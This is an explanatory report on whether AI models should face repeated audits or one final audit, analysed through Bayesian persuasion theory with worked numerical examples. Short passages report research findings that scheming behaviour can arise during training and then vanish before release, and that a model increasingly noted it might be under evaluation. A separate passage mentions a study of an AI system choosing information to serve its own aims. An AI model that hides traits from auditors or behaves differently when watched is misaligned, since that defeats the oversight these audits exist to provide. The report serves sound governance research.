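# Repeated audits or one final audit before an AI model is released: what the theory of public testing implies

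## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Companies that build the most capable AI models spend months training and testing a model before they release it. A regulator that wants outside evidence of safety can require audits at several points during those months or one audit at the end. In this report, an audit is a test of a model or its developer whose result affects whether the developer may release the model. Interim audits take place while the developer is still changing the model, and the final audit takes place just before the release decision.

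*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses a more demanding definition, in which third parties with deep access to non-public information verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. The difference hardly matters for the theory, because economists call any such test an experiment and describe it only by how often each result occurs when the model is safe and how often when it is dangerous.

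*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) describes testing shortly before release as the dominant paradigm and calls for ongoing audits during development and deployment. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some evaluators want third-party tests during training rather than right before release. These proposals seem to conflict with a theorem in information economics, which shows that one suitably designed test can replace any sequence of tests if every test is public and a single decision follows. The evaluators and the theorem can both be right, because they mostly concern different things. Explaining why requires a few terms and one worked example.

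### A release decision in numbers

In this example, a model is either safe or dangerous. Real models are safe for some uses and not for others, and the theory allows more than two states, but two are enough here. Before any audit, the regulator thinks the model is safe with probability 0.6, which is called the prior. The release decision is the regulator's one-time choice between releasing the model and refusing. Releasing a safe model is worth +1 to the regulator, releasing a dangerous one is worth −4, and refusing is worth 0.

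If $q$ is the probability of safety when the regulator decides, release is worth

$$q \times 1 + (1-q)\times(-4) = 5q - 4,$$

which is zero or more only if $q \geq 0.8$. At the prior of 0.6 release would be worth −1, so without an audit the regulator refuses. At exactly 0.8 it is indifferent, and the usual convention is that it then does what the developer would like.

*Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) sets up drug approval in the same way, with a gain from approving a good drug, a loss from approving a bad one and nothing from rejection. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025) uses payoffs of +1 and −3 in an example about a new product, which gives a cutoff of 3/4. The −4 used here is not an estimate. A regulator who thought a dangerous release fifty times as bad as a safe release is good would need the probability that the model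 is safe to be about 0.98.

Suppose the regulator orders an audit that 90% of safe models and 20% of dangerous ones pass, and the model passes. By Bayes' rule, the new probability that the model is safe, called the posterior, is the probability that it is safe and passes divided by the probability that it passes.

$$P(\text{safe}\mid\text{pass}) = \frac{0.9\times 0.6}{0.9\times 0.6 + 0.2\times 0.4} = \frac{0.54}{0.62}\approx 0.87$$

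That is above 0.8, so the regulator releases the model. If the model had failed, the same calculation would have given 0.06/0.38, or about 0.16, and the regulator would have refused.

The audit returns a pass 62% of the time and a fail 38% of the time, and the average of the two posteriors, weighted by those frequencies, equals the prior of 0.6. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) builds its analysis on this property. No audit can raise a rational regulator's confidence on average, so the designer can only choose how often each result occurs and how far it moves that confidence.

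The calculation also needs the pass rates, so a "public result" means the outcome of a test together with the test's design. If half of all dangerous models passed, instead of a fifth, the same outcome, a pass, would give a posterior probability of safety of 0.54/0.74, or about 0.73, and the regulator would refuse.

### Added value, and for whom

An audit's value to the regulator is the payoff it can expect with the audit minus the payoff it can expect without. For the developer, suppose that release is worth 1 whatever the model is like, as it is for the drug company in Henry and Ottaviani's model. The developer's expected payoff is then just the chance of release. Here are five possibilities with the prior at 0.6:

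| Audit | Safe models that pass | Dangerous models that pass | Probability of safety after a pass | Regulator's expected payoff | Chance of release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0 | 0 |
| Weak | 90% | 50% | 0.73 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary | 90% | 20% | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Lenient | 100% | 25% | 0.86 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The weak audit changes the regulator's belief but has no value, because the regulator refuses to approve the model whatever the result. The regulator slightly prefers the ordinary audit to the lenient one, while the developer prefers the lenient one by a wider margin. The perfect audit is by far the best for the regulator, but the developer prefers either of the two that let some dangerous models through. Whether interim audits add value therefore depends on whether we mean value to the regulator or to the developer.

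For choosing a schedule, an interim audit adds value if a schedule that includes it does better than the best available final audit alone. Doing better than no audit or a mediocre final audit is not enough. Adding an interim audit before a mediocre final audit will often help, but so would improving the final audit.

I.J. Good proved in 1967 that a coherent decision maker always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the argument to a 1931 paper by Hosiasson and adds that Frank Ramsey had also anticipated it in an unpublished note. The proof covers one person who gathers free evidence and then decides. A regulator's position is different because the developer may behave differently once it expects the audit, and because audits cost money and take time.

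A developer can also gain more from an audit than the chance of release. According to Brundage and colleagues, a rigorous audit can help a developer find problems before they turn into costly incidents, earn trust from business customers and government agencies, provide evidence for a court, and gain an edge in procurement. Some of these benefits would make a developer want a stricter audit than the lenient one in the table.

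For the public, the example's weak point is that it assigns a zero to any model the regulator refuses to release, which assumes that such a model harms nobody. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, disputes this in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). It names three dangers before release: outsiders may steal the model, employees may misuse it, and the model itself may pursue unintended goals while the company trains it or uses it internally. If METR is right, a schedule of audits can be worth more to the public than a count of good and bad releases would suggest.

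The example also assumes a regulator with the power to refuse. Axios found that safety testing before deployment still depends on companies voluntarily cooperating with outside evaluators.

### Three kinds of commitment

Commitment is the ability to bind oneself in advance to a test, disclosure or decision. Discussions of audits conflate three commitments that belong to different parties.

One assumption is that the developer commits to disclosing later results. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, a sender chooses a test, and a receiver sees the result and decides. Here the developer is the sender and the regulator is the receiver. The sender cannot distort or conceal a result once it is known. Kamenica and Gentzkow defend this assumption with real cases. For example, American prosecutors must by law hand over evidence that favours the accused, and researchers must register a clinical trial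 before they enrol anyone if they want a major journal to consider the results.

Arieli and Stewart point out that the assumption has several parts: the receiver knows which test the sender chose, the sender discloses everything, and the sender cannot fabricate results. A developer might well be unable to forge an outside auditor's report but still be free to run tests without reporting them. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) models that situation. The sender starts with a public test and may then run more, choosing each based on the result of the last. The receiver sees only the outcomes the sender discloses and does not know how many further tests the sender ran.

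A developer that cannot make this commitment to disclose is not necessarily hiding anything. Kamenica and Gentzkow also mention a soft drink maker that runs a public taste test, where everybody sees both the test and the outcome. If auditors publish every result along with the test's design, the developer needs to promise disclosure only if it also runs private tests.

Whether the regulator can commit to later audits is a separate question. Suppose it announces audits in the third and sixth months, and the developer takes care because of them. By the sixth month the regulator expects to find nothing, so it has reason to skip the expensive audit. A developer that foresees this will take less care from the start. *Auditing Without Commitment* (Khalil, 1997) studies a contract between a principal and an agent when the principal cannot commit to auditing. The contract has to give the agent a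 reason to comply and the principal a reason to audit, and an audit is more likely than it would be if the principal could commit.

The regulator may also commit to a decision rule, which is a promise about what it will do with the results. In the running example, a regulator might announce that it will release only if the probability is at least 0.95, hoping to push the developer towards a more demanding audit. Suppose the audit then gives a posterior of 0.9. Release is worth 5 × 0.9 − 4 = 0.5, and refusing is worth nothing. Without some way to bind itself, the regulator will release, and a developer that knows this will ignore the announcement.

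In Henry and Ottaviani's account, the American drug regulator acquired the power to commit to a standard of evidence over time. The 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act required companies to submit safety data before marketing, and the Food and Drug Administration gradually gained the power to ask for more when the data did not satisfy it. After the 1962 amendments, the agency can be seen as committing to a standard before research starts, for instance by fixing the margin of error. In their model, when research is costly to the company, the evaluator does best by committing to a more lenient standard than it would insist on without commitment, because a company that faces too high a bar gives up on research too early.

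The regulator can have either of its two commitments without the other. In *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026), a firm's principal commits to a public study of demand but not to how it will act on the report. *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment* (Ahmadzadeh, 2026) compares a regulator that can commit only to inspections with one that can commit only to emission standards, and finds that the second does at least as well. The second regulator commits to a standard so strict if it fails to inspect that the firm would walk away and leave it with nothing, which makes inspecting the regulator's own best choice. A law that bars the release of any unaudited model might work similarly for AI, but this is only an analogy, because Ahmadzadeh's firm already knows its own type, while an AI developer may not know whether its model is safe. Ahmadzadeh notes that a regulator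 might lack commitment because courts may find vague or probabilistic promises hard to enforce, and because political pressure may make it abandon a plan that was best when it chose it.

In the question about repeated audits, the developer does not commit to disclosing later results, and in the baseline the regulator does not commit to a decision rule. The regulator also has no private channel to the developer. It sees only what is public and releases the model if the probability of safety has reached 0.8. A statute with fixed dates commits the regulator to holding later audits, while audits at its discretion involve no such commitment. This difference does not affect the baseline theorem, because a single test can reproduce what a public sequence of audits would have revealed. It matters a good deal once the developer's effort depends on which audits it expects.

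### How many audits, and when

The choice between several audits during development and one before release combines the questions of how many audits to hold and when to hold them. A regulator could hold three audits in the last week before release, or a single audit halfway through training. The number of audits affects how much evidence the regulator collects, while their timing affects what there is to examine, how old the evidence is when the regulator decides, and what anyone can still prevent.

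The theorem is about the number of tests. In the basic model in Kamenica (2019), *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, the sender chooses a test, the receiver sees which test was chosen, chance determines the state and then the result, and the receiver sees the result and acts. If the sender would want to run another test after seeing the first result, it can build that plan into the first test. No time passes in this sequence, and nobody can steal the AI model or use it partway through.

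Most arguments for auditing early are about timing. METR recommends that developers test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest, because a test just before release cannot prevent theft or sabotage that has already happened. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, made the same point in a post quoted by Axios, writing, "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm." This concern calls for one early audit rather than several late ones.

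Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) add in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that scheming-related behaviour, in which a model appears to follow instructions while covertly pursuing another goal, can increase during training and then disappear from view, so an auditor who tests only the released version finds no trace of it. They also report that the share of cases in which OpenAI's o3 mentioned that it might be under evaluation rose from 2% to more than 20% during one stretch of training. This is good evidence that such traits change during training, but it doesn't show a trait appearing and then vanishing, which is what a final audit would miss.

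Even there, a final audit can sometimes recover early evidence. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators examine intermediate checkpoints, the versions of a model that a developer saves during training, along with the developer's own test records. If the developer keeps these and hands them over intact, an auditor in the ninth month can examine evidence from the third, but cannot undo anything that happened in between.

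Some proposals for more audits are also about when to audit. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They would match the frequency of audits to how fast things change, with a deep review of governance and safety culture once or twice a year, a review triggered by each major event such as a training run or a release, and continuous automated monitoring of the live system's behaviour. They would repeat the audit because the old result no longer describes the current system. Audits at different stages may also examine different things. Apollo Research's *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (2023) distinguishes audits of training design, security, deployment and governance from evaluations of the AI system, and an audit of a training plan is most useful before training starts.

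A calendar rule leaves both the number and timing of audits partly to chance. Charnock and colleagues note that Illinois requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with its AI law. A company that releases four models in a year could meet that requirement with one audit, which might fall a week before one release and eleven months before another.

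To isolate the effect of the number of audits, we have to hold timing fixed. This means that every audit comes before the same release decision, the model doesn't change, and nothing irreversible happens before that decision. A second audit can then contribute only information, and the theorem is about whether one audit could have supplied it.

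## Why one final audit can replace any sequence of public audits

The regulator in the running example decides once, based only on the probability of safety it has reached by then. One test can therefore replace a sequence of audits if it produces the same final probabilities equally often, because it then leads to the same releases. Such a test always exists under the conditions listed at the end of this section. The short proof applies Kamenica and Gentzkow's general model of a sender and a receiver to AI audits.

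### The developer's best single test

Kamenica and Gentzkow begin with a prosecutor who wants a conviction whatever the truth is, and a judge who wants the right verdict. Both think there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses the investigation, including which forensic tests to order, and must report the full outcome. An investigation that always uncovered the truth would lead to a conviction 30% of the time. The prosecutor's best investigation incriminates every guilty defendant and also three in seven innocent ones. It gives an incriminating result in 60% of cases, and half of those defendants are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. The judge knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions, but still can't do better than convict on this evidence.

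To find the best test in general, it is easier to choose posteriors than to choose tests. The posteriors from any test average out to the prior, as the last section showed. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only restriction. Take any list of posteriors, with a frequency for each, that averages out to the prior. Some test produces exactly that list, and they write the test down. In the running example, where the prior is 0.6, suppose we want the posterior $q$ to occur with frequency $\tau(q)$. The test should then return the result labelled $q$ with these probabilities:

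$$P(q\mid\text{safe})=\frac{q\,\tau(q)}{0.6},\qquad P(q\mid\text{dangerous})=\frac{(1-q)\,\tau(q)}{0.4}.$$

Applying Bayes' rule to these numbers gives back $q$. Because the posteriors average 0.6, the probabilities for safe models add up to 1, as do those for dangerous models.

The developer's payoff depends on the posterior in a simple way. It gets 1 if the posterior is at least 0.8, because the regulator then releases the model, and 0 otherwise. On a graph, this is a flat line at zero that jumps to one at 0.8. A test that leads to two posteriors gives the developer an average of the payoffs at those two points. That average lies on the straight line joining them, directly above the prior. The developer wants the highest such line, and the curve that these highest points trace out is the concave closure:

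$$V(q)=\begin{cases} q/0.8 & \text{if } q\le 0.8,\\ 1 & \text{if } q>0.8.\end{cases}$$

Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the height of this curve at the prior is the most the sender can get from any test. Here the height is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The best line runs from a posterior of 0 to a posterior of 0.8, so the developer's best test gives a posterior of 0 a quarter of the time and 0.8 three quarters of the time. By the formula above, every safe model passes this test, and so do 37.5% of dangerous ones.

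The ceiling of 0.75 can also be derived without geometry. The regulator releases a model only if it is at least 80% likely to be safe. If it releases with probability $r$, the probability that the model is both safe and released is at least $0.8r$. This cannot exceed 0.6, the overall probability that the model is safe, so $r$ cannot exceed 0.75. The lenient audit in the earlier table gave only a 70% chance of release because a pass raised the probability of safety to 0.86, more than the regulator required.

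The regulator is indifferent at exactly 0.8, but the result does not depend on its choosing to release there. If it refused whenever it was indifferent, the developer could aim for 0.801 and still win release about 74.9% of the time. *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2024) shows that, in models with finitely many states and actions, the result usually does not depend on how the receiver (here, the regulator) breaks ties. It is enough that every action that is optimal for the receiver at some belief is the only optimal one at some other belief. This condition holds here because release is the only best choice at 0.9 and refusal is the only best choice at 0.5.

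This geometry predates the literature on persuasion. Kamenica traces it to work that Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler did in the 1960s for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. One worry was that the way Americans negotiated over a series of conferences might reveal to the Soviets what was in the US arsenal. Aumann and Maschler modelled this as a game that two players repeat forever, where only one of them knows which game they are playing. They needed the concave closure to work out how much information the informed player should reveal.

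### Turning a sequence into one test

A sequence of audits can branch, since the result of the first audit may determine what the second one examines. In *Sequential Persuasion Using Limited Experiments* (Ni, Shen and Tang, 2023), the sender runs a test, the receiver updates its belief, and the sender then picks the next test based on everything that has happened so far. A history is the list of tests and beliefs along one branch, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps. The chance that the receiver ends up with a given belief is the sum of the probabilities of all the histories that end there.

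The proof that one test can replace the sequence has three steps.

First, the final posteriors average out to the prior. At each test, the average of the possible new beliefs equals the belief just before the test. If $q_t$ is the belief after the $t$-th audit, then averaging over all the branches gives

$$E[q_n]=E[q_{n-1}]=\dots=E[q_1]=q_0=0.6.$$

Second, because the final posteriors average to the prior, a single test can produce them. We put the posteriors and their frequencies into the formula from the previous subsection to calculate how often safe and dangerous models should get each result.

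Third, the regulator makes the same decisions, because they depend only on its final belief, and it reaches each belief as often after the single test as after the sequence. It also releases equally many dangerous models under both schedules, because a fraction $q$ of the models at posterior $q$ are safe in either case. Expected payoffs are therefore the same for the regulator, the developer, and anyone else who cares only about whether the model is safe and whether the regulator releases it.

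Kamenica notes in his survey that any sequence of signals ends in some distribution of posteriors that averages to the prior, so the sender might as well produce its favourite such distribution at the outset. He assumes that the state and the available actions stay the same and that nobody cares when the receiver acts.

The final auditor could carry out the entire planned sequence in one visit, including any choices of test that depend on earlier results, and give the regulator the complete list of results. Under Bayes' rule, the regulator would reach the same probability of safety whether the results arrived together or months apart. The regulator starts with the odds of safety, which are 1.5 to 1 if the probability is 0.6, and multiplies them by a ratio for each result. That ratio is how likely the result is for a safe model divided by how likely it is for a dangerous one, given the earlier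 results. The product doesn't depend on when the regulator does the multiplication.

The formula discards more than the list does, keeping only the final posterior. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the receiver needs even less, because the sender can merge all the results that lead to the same action into a single recommendation, and the receiver will still follow it. For a decision between release and refusal, a pass or a fail is enough. An actual regulator might want the details for other purposes, such as deciding what the developer should fix, but this would be a second decision.

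### Splitting the test in two

Suppose the developer holds a first audit that moves the probability of safety from 0.6 to either 0.7 or 0.4. For these to average 0.6, the first must occur two thirds of the time and the second one third. The developer then chooses the best second audit for whichever belief it has reached. From 0.7, its chance of release is 0.7/0.8, or 0.875. From 0.4, it is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. Altogether the chance of release is

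$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 0.875+\tfrac{1}{3}\times 0.5=0.75,$$

which is what one audit achieved. The pass rates show how the pieces fit together:

| Audit | Safe models that pass | Dangerous models that pass |
|---|---|---|
| First | 7/9 | 1/2 |
| Second, if the model passed the first | all | 7/12 |
| Second, if the model failed the first | all | 1/6 |

Every safe model passes the second audit, whatever happened in the first. A dangerous model passes the second audit with probability ½ × 7/12 + ½ × 1/6 = 3/8, or 37.5%, the same as in the single test. The odds that a model is safe after it passes the second audit are also the same as after passing the single test. These odds start at 1.5. If the model passes the first audit, they rise to 7/3, and if it fails, they fall to 2/3. In either case, passing the second audit brings them to 4, which is a probability of 0.8.

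A different first audit can make the developer worse off. Suppose it moves the probability of safety to 0.9 or 0.3, each half the time. At 0.9 the regulator will release the model without further testing. At 0.3 the best second audit gives a chance of release of 0.3/0.8, or 0.375. The total is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.375 = 0.6875, which is less than 0.75. The developer loses because the first audit sometimes raises the belief to 0.9 when 0.8 would have been enough. On the graph, the concave closure is a straight line up to 0.8 and bends there, so an audit lowers the best achievable chance of release only if it splits the belief between points on either side of the bend.

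The regulator gains from this waste. Releasing the model at 0.9 is worth 0.5 to the regulator and happens half the time, so the schedule is worth 0.25. A single final audit that passes all safe models and 21.875% of dangerous ones gives the same 0.6875 chance of release and the same value of 0.25. The regulator does better than under the developer's favourite test because fewer dangerous models get through, and one audit is enough to achieve that.

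### Why the developer needs no promise about later tests

So far the developer has followed a plan for both audits. In practice it may be unable to commit to the second one. It could announce two audits and cancel the second if the first went well, or add another if the first went badly. If all tests are public, this freedom makes no difference to what the developer can achieve.

After the developer's best single test, the regulator's posterior probability that the model is safe is either 0 or 0.8. At 0.8 the regulator releases the model, so another test could not raise the developer's payoff and might lower it. At 0 the regulator is certain that the model is dangerous, and no further result can change that belief. The developer therefore has no reason to test again. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is true of every optimal test. The developer could have built any further test into the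 original one, so if testing again would raise its payoff, the original test was not optimal.

The same conclusion follows if the developer chooses audits step by step. After the first audit produces a belief $q_1$, the developer chooses the second audit that suits it best, which gives it $V(q_1)$. The first choice therefore gives it an average of $V(q_1)$ over beliefs that average 0.6. Since $V$ is concave, that average can't exceed $V(0.6)$, or 0.75. The developer can reach 0.75 by running its best test first or by leaving that test for the second audit. Kobayashi (2025) makes the same point in a footnote to a two-step model in *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion*. Because the receiver acts only at the end, it doesn't matter whether the sender commits to the second test at the outset or chooses it after seeing the first result.

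A developer would want to test again if its first audit was not the one that gave it the best chance of release. For example, 90% of safe models and 20% of dangerous ones pass the ordinary audit from the earlier table, and a model that fails still has about a 16% chance of being safe. The developer could then ask for a second public audit, designed so that a pass raises the probability of safety to exactly 0.8. It would pass about 20% of the time, which would raise its overall chance of release from 0.62 to 0.695. The regulator's payoff would stay at 0.22, because it is indifferent between releasing and blocking a model at a probability of 0.8. Repeated attempts do no harm here because the regulator sees the first failure and takes it into account.

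The developer's inability to commit does matter when the regulator is counting on a later audit that the developer would rather avoid. Suppose the developer promises a perfect second audit, and the first audit brings the probability of safety to 0.9. Going ahead with the second would give the developer a 90% chance of release, while cancelling it makes release certain, so the developer cancels. The regulator's expected payoff is then 0.5, instead of the 0.9 it would have been with the perfect audit. A regulator with the power to require a perfect audit can avoid this problem by requiring one before any release, because a single audit leaves the developer no later promise to break.

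Kamenica and Gentzkow also let the sender see the result privately and be vague about it or keep quiet, as long as it does not lie and the receiver knows which test it ran. The possible outcomes are the same as when the sender must report everything. In the running example, a regulator that knew an audit had taken place would treat silence as a fail. They also show that no other way of communicating gives the sender more than it gets in their model, so a developer less able to commit cannot get more than 0.75 either.

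### Who designs the test

When the developer designs the audit, the regulator gains nothing from it. Three quarters of the time the regulator releases a model at a probability of exactly 0.8, where release is worth 5 × 0.8 − 4 = 0. Otherwise it refuses, so it gets 0 overall, the same as without an audit. The judge also gains nothing. Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone and is right 70% of the time. With the prosecutor's investigation, the judge acquits 40% of defendants, all of them innocent, and convicts 60%, half of them guilty, so is still right 70% of the time. Kamenica and Gentzkow find the same thing in an example where a firm decides how much customers can learn from a free trial. The firm's best trial leaves those who buy just willing to buy, and the firm captures the whole benefit of the information.

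If the regulator designs the audit and can make it perfect, the audit is worth 0.6, as in the earlier table. Dividing the audit into stages changes neither figure:

| Schedule | Possible final probabilities of safety | Chance of release | Regulator's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's best test, in one audit | 0 or 0.8 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Audit leading to 0.7 or 0.4, then the developer's best test | 0 or 0.8 | 0.75 | 0 |
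| Audit leading to 0.9 or 0.3, then the developer's best test if needed | 0, 0.8 or 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| Perfect test, in one audit | 0 or 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Audit leading to 0.7 or 0.4, then a perfect test | 0 or 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

A law that required five audits but let the developer decide what each one measured could leave the regulator no better off than a law that required none. In this model, the regulator should first seek control over how strict the audit is. The size of the gap between 0 and 0.6 depends on the example's payoffs, and real audits are never perfect, so the best feasible audit would be worth less than 0.6. Because the developer can choose any test, an audit the developer designs is worth 0 to the regulator under other payoffs too, as long as the regulator would refuse release without an audit and the developer wants release whatever the AI model is like.

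This last condition matters a lot. Suppose the developer still gains 1 from releasing a safe model but gets $b$ from releasing a dangerous one. Its lenient test releases all the safe models, which have a total probability of 0.6, and dangerous models with a total probability of 0.15. The developer's payoff is then $0.6+0.15b$, compared with 0.6 from a perfect audit. If $b$ is positive, the developer prefers the lenient test. If $b$ is even slightly negative, because of lawsuits or damage to its reputation, it prefers the perfect audit, as the regulator does. Kamenica and Gentzkow find a similarly abrupt switch in an example about a lobbyist who can pay for a study to influence a politician. If the lobbyist's interests are close enough to the politician's, the lobbyist's best study reveals everything, and if they are too far apart, the lobbyist is better off with no study. So making developers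 liable for harm might improve the audits they design more than requiring them to repeat those audits would.

*Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026) also studies the receiver's share, using a persuasion model in which the sender is an AI system that knows more than its human user and has different aims. It examines how much the user can still gain when the AI chooses the information scheme that best serves its own objective. This differs from auditing a developer, and the paper does not cover audit schedules.

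### The conditions behind the result

A single test can reproduce the final beliefs from a sequence of tests, but not what happens along the way. *Dynamic Pricing of Information* (Chen, Ishida and Suen, 2025) gives an example where this matters even though the information is identical. A seller offers tests to a buyer who will earn $100 for guessing correctly which of two states is true. Based on private information, the buyer thinks the first state has a probability of either 0.75 or 0.3. The seller can offer a buyer who starts at 0.75 a single imperfect test for $22.22, or split that test into two stages. The first stage is priced at about $15.68 and the second at $13.85, and the buyer needs the second only if the first result points to the second state. The buyer who starts at 0.75 still expects to pay $22.22 in total. A buyer who starts at 0.3 thinks the second payment is more likely,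 so expects to pay about $25.68.

The split therefore makes this offer less attractive to the buyer it was not intended for, so the seller can earn more. The seller earns $26.11 on average with the best single-stage menu and $27.20 with the best two-stage menu. Any sequence of tests in the model gives the same information as some single test, but the payments depend on the path of test results. Splitting an AI audit could likewise matter if anybody pays, acts or changes course between the first audit and the last.

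The baseline consists of two claims. A single test can reproduce any given sequence of tests, and the developer gains nothing from being able to choose later tests as it goes along. The claims rest on eight conditions, some of which matter for only one claim.

- Any test is available. The single replacement test has to be one that the final auditor can actually carry out. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that this does not require a test that reveals the whole truth, because we can redefine the state as the result of the most informative test available. "Safe" would then mean "would pass the best audit anyone can run". The sender must still be able to run every less informative version of that test. Koessler, Laclau and colleagues (2022), in *Long information design*, state a weaker condition that is also enough: whatever two tests in a row can achieve, some single available test can achieve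 too. If the final auditor has time for only one noisy test, this fails.

- The parties start from the same prior and update by Bayes' rule. The first claim needs only Bayes' rule, since a regulator with a different prior would still reach the same conclusion from the full list of results as from the results one by one. The shared prior enters when we calculate what the developer expects to gain. Kobayashi proves that, for a broad class of updating rules, timing is irrelevant in every setting only if the rule gives the same answer for results that arrive together and results that arrive in turn.

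- One party designs all the tests. Koessler and colleagues note that several stages are irrelevant with a single designer, but become relevant when two designers can respond to each other's disclosures.

- Nobody makes a decision before the last result, such as starting to use the model internally or stopping the training run.

- Tests are free and take no time. In *Keeping the Listener Engaged*, a 2020 paper on dynamic persuasion, both sides pay a cost for as long as the sender keeps testing, and the receiver can end the process at any moment by taking an irreversible action. The order and speed of the evidence then affect the outcome.

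- The model does not change. Kamenica lists a changing state among the circumstances in which the timing of information becomes important, together with past behaviour that affects later options and disagreement over when the receiver should act.

- The audits do not affect how anyone behaves. The prior of 0.6 is the same in every row of the table above. If a developer works harder on safety because it expects an audit in the third month, the schedule changes the probability that the model is safe, and calculations that hold that probability fixed no longer apply.

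- Everyone sees every result and knows the design of each test. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* shows that private extra tests can hurt the developer itself. If the receiver is sufficiently unsure how many more tests the sender can run, and the sender could profit from showing only some of them after its best public test, then the sender can't obtain the payoff it would have had with full commitment.

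## When audits are noisy, limited or repeat the same errors

The replacement proof assumes the final auditor can run whatever test the formula requires. Real auditors have only a few tests to choose from, each with its own errors. If all of those tests are weak, a second audit can help a lot, but only if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first.

### Two passes from the same noisy audit

Suppose only one audit is available, and 90% of safe models and 40% of dangerous ones pass it. The regulator still starts with a 0.6 probability that the model is safe and needs 0.8 to approve it. A pass raises the probability to 0.54/0.70, or 0.771, and a fail lowers it to 0.06/0.30, or 0.2. The regulator refuses approval in both cases, so the audit has no value to the regulator or the developer.

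Now suppose the auditor runs it twice, and the two runs err independently. This means that for a model of a given type, safe or dangerous, the first result is no help in predicting the second. After two passes,

$$P(\text{safe}\mid\text{two passes})=\frac{0.6\times 0.9^2}{0.6\times 0.9^2+0.4\times 0.4^2}=\frac{0.486}{0.550}\approx 0.884.$$

The regulator releases the model 55% of the time and expects a payoff of 0.486 − 4 × 0.064 = 0.23. After one pass and one fail, the probability is 0.36, so the regulator refuses to release the model.

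Together, the two runs are equivalent to a single test that 81% of safe models and 16% of dangerous ones pass. The menu did not include that test, but an auditor can create it by doing both runs in the last week before release. The example is therefore a reason to test more, but not to test earlier.

Running the second audit only if a model passes the first leads to the same decisions as always running both, and takes 1.7 audits on average instead of 2, because 30% of models fail the first. An auditor can do this in the last week too, if there is time to wait for the first result.

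The regulator and developer disagree about how long to continue auditing. Each pass multiplies the odds of safety by 2.25, and each fail divides them by 6. The odds start at 1.5 and must reach 4, so two passes are enough and the developer would stop there. The regulator would rather hold a third audit, since a pass would raise the probability of safety to 0.945 and a fail would prevent a bad release. After one fail, a model needs four passes in all to recover, and a developer would like the chance to earn them.

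| Schedule | Average number of audits | Chance of release | Regulator's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One audit | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Two audits, whatever the first result | 2 | 0.55 | 0.23 |
| Second audit only after a pass | 1.7 | 0.55 | 0.23 |
| Three audits, ending at the first fail | 2.25 | 0.46 | 0.335 |
| Up to five audits, ending once the probability reaches 0.8 or no longer can | 2.6 | 0.64 | 0.26 |

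Even though the developer gets second chances, the regulator does better in the last row than with two audits, because it sees every failure and demands more passes to make up for each one.

### What a limited menu can achieve

Ni and colleagues work out the most a sender can gain when it may use only certain tests, but as many of them as it likes. They say the choice of tests may be limited because the sender lacks the technology, privacy law forbids some disclosures, or the receiver can interpret only simple tests. A receiver will also ignore a test that barely changes its belief if reading the result takes effort.

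Their answer generalises the concave closure, on which no test, starting from any belief, leads on average to a higher point. With a limited menu, the curve has to pass this check only for the tests on the menu. If $v$ is the sender's payoff, the ceiling is the lowest curve $g$ that satisfies

$$g(q)\ge v(q)\quad\text{and}\quad g(q)\ge\sum_j\lambda_j\,g(q_j)$$

for every available test that takes the belief from $q$ to $q_j$ with frequency $\lambda_j$. A shorter menu imposes fewer conditions, so the ceiling is the same or lower. Any curve that meets the conditions gives an upper bound, which helps because finding one such curve is often easier than finding the lowest.

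For the noisy audit, the second condition is

$$g(q)\ge(0.4+0.5q)\,g(q^{+})+(0.6-0.5q)\,g(q^{-}),$$

where $q^{+}$ and $q^{-}$ are the beliefs after a pass and a fail. A developer that could repeat this audit for ever would get a 68% chance of release. It would already have 64% with at most five audits and 67% with at most eight. With unrestricted tests it could have had 75%.

The missing seven points come from overshooting 0.8, as in the earlier split into 0.9 and 0.3. Two passes raise the regulator's belief to 0.884, and the other routes to release also end above 0.8. This overshoot is again wasted for the developer but benefits the regulator, whose payoff under unlimited repetition is about 0.27.

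A sequence of limited tests can sometimes achieve the same payoff as unrestricted testing. Ni and colleagues show when this happens. There must be a set of intermediate beliefs, and at each of them some available test must lead only to other beliefs in the set or to the ideal final beliefs. The set must include the prior, unless the prior is already an ideal final belief. The result assumes that the menu of tests includes any test that its members approximate arbitrarily well, and that each informative test removes at least some fixed amount of uncertainty.

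The split audit in the last section has this property, with intermediate beliefs of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.4. If an auditor could run only the three tests in that example, the best single test would give the developer a 67% chance of release, while the sequence would give 75%. The series is therefore better for the developer than any one of the tests, though again the whole series could take place at the end.

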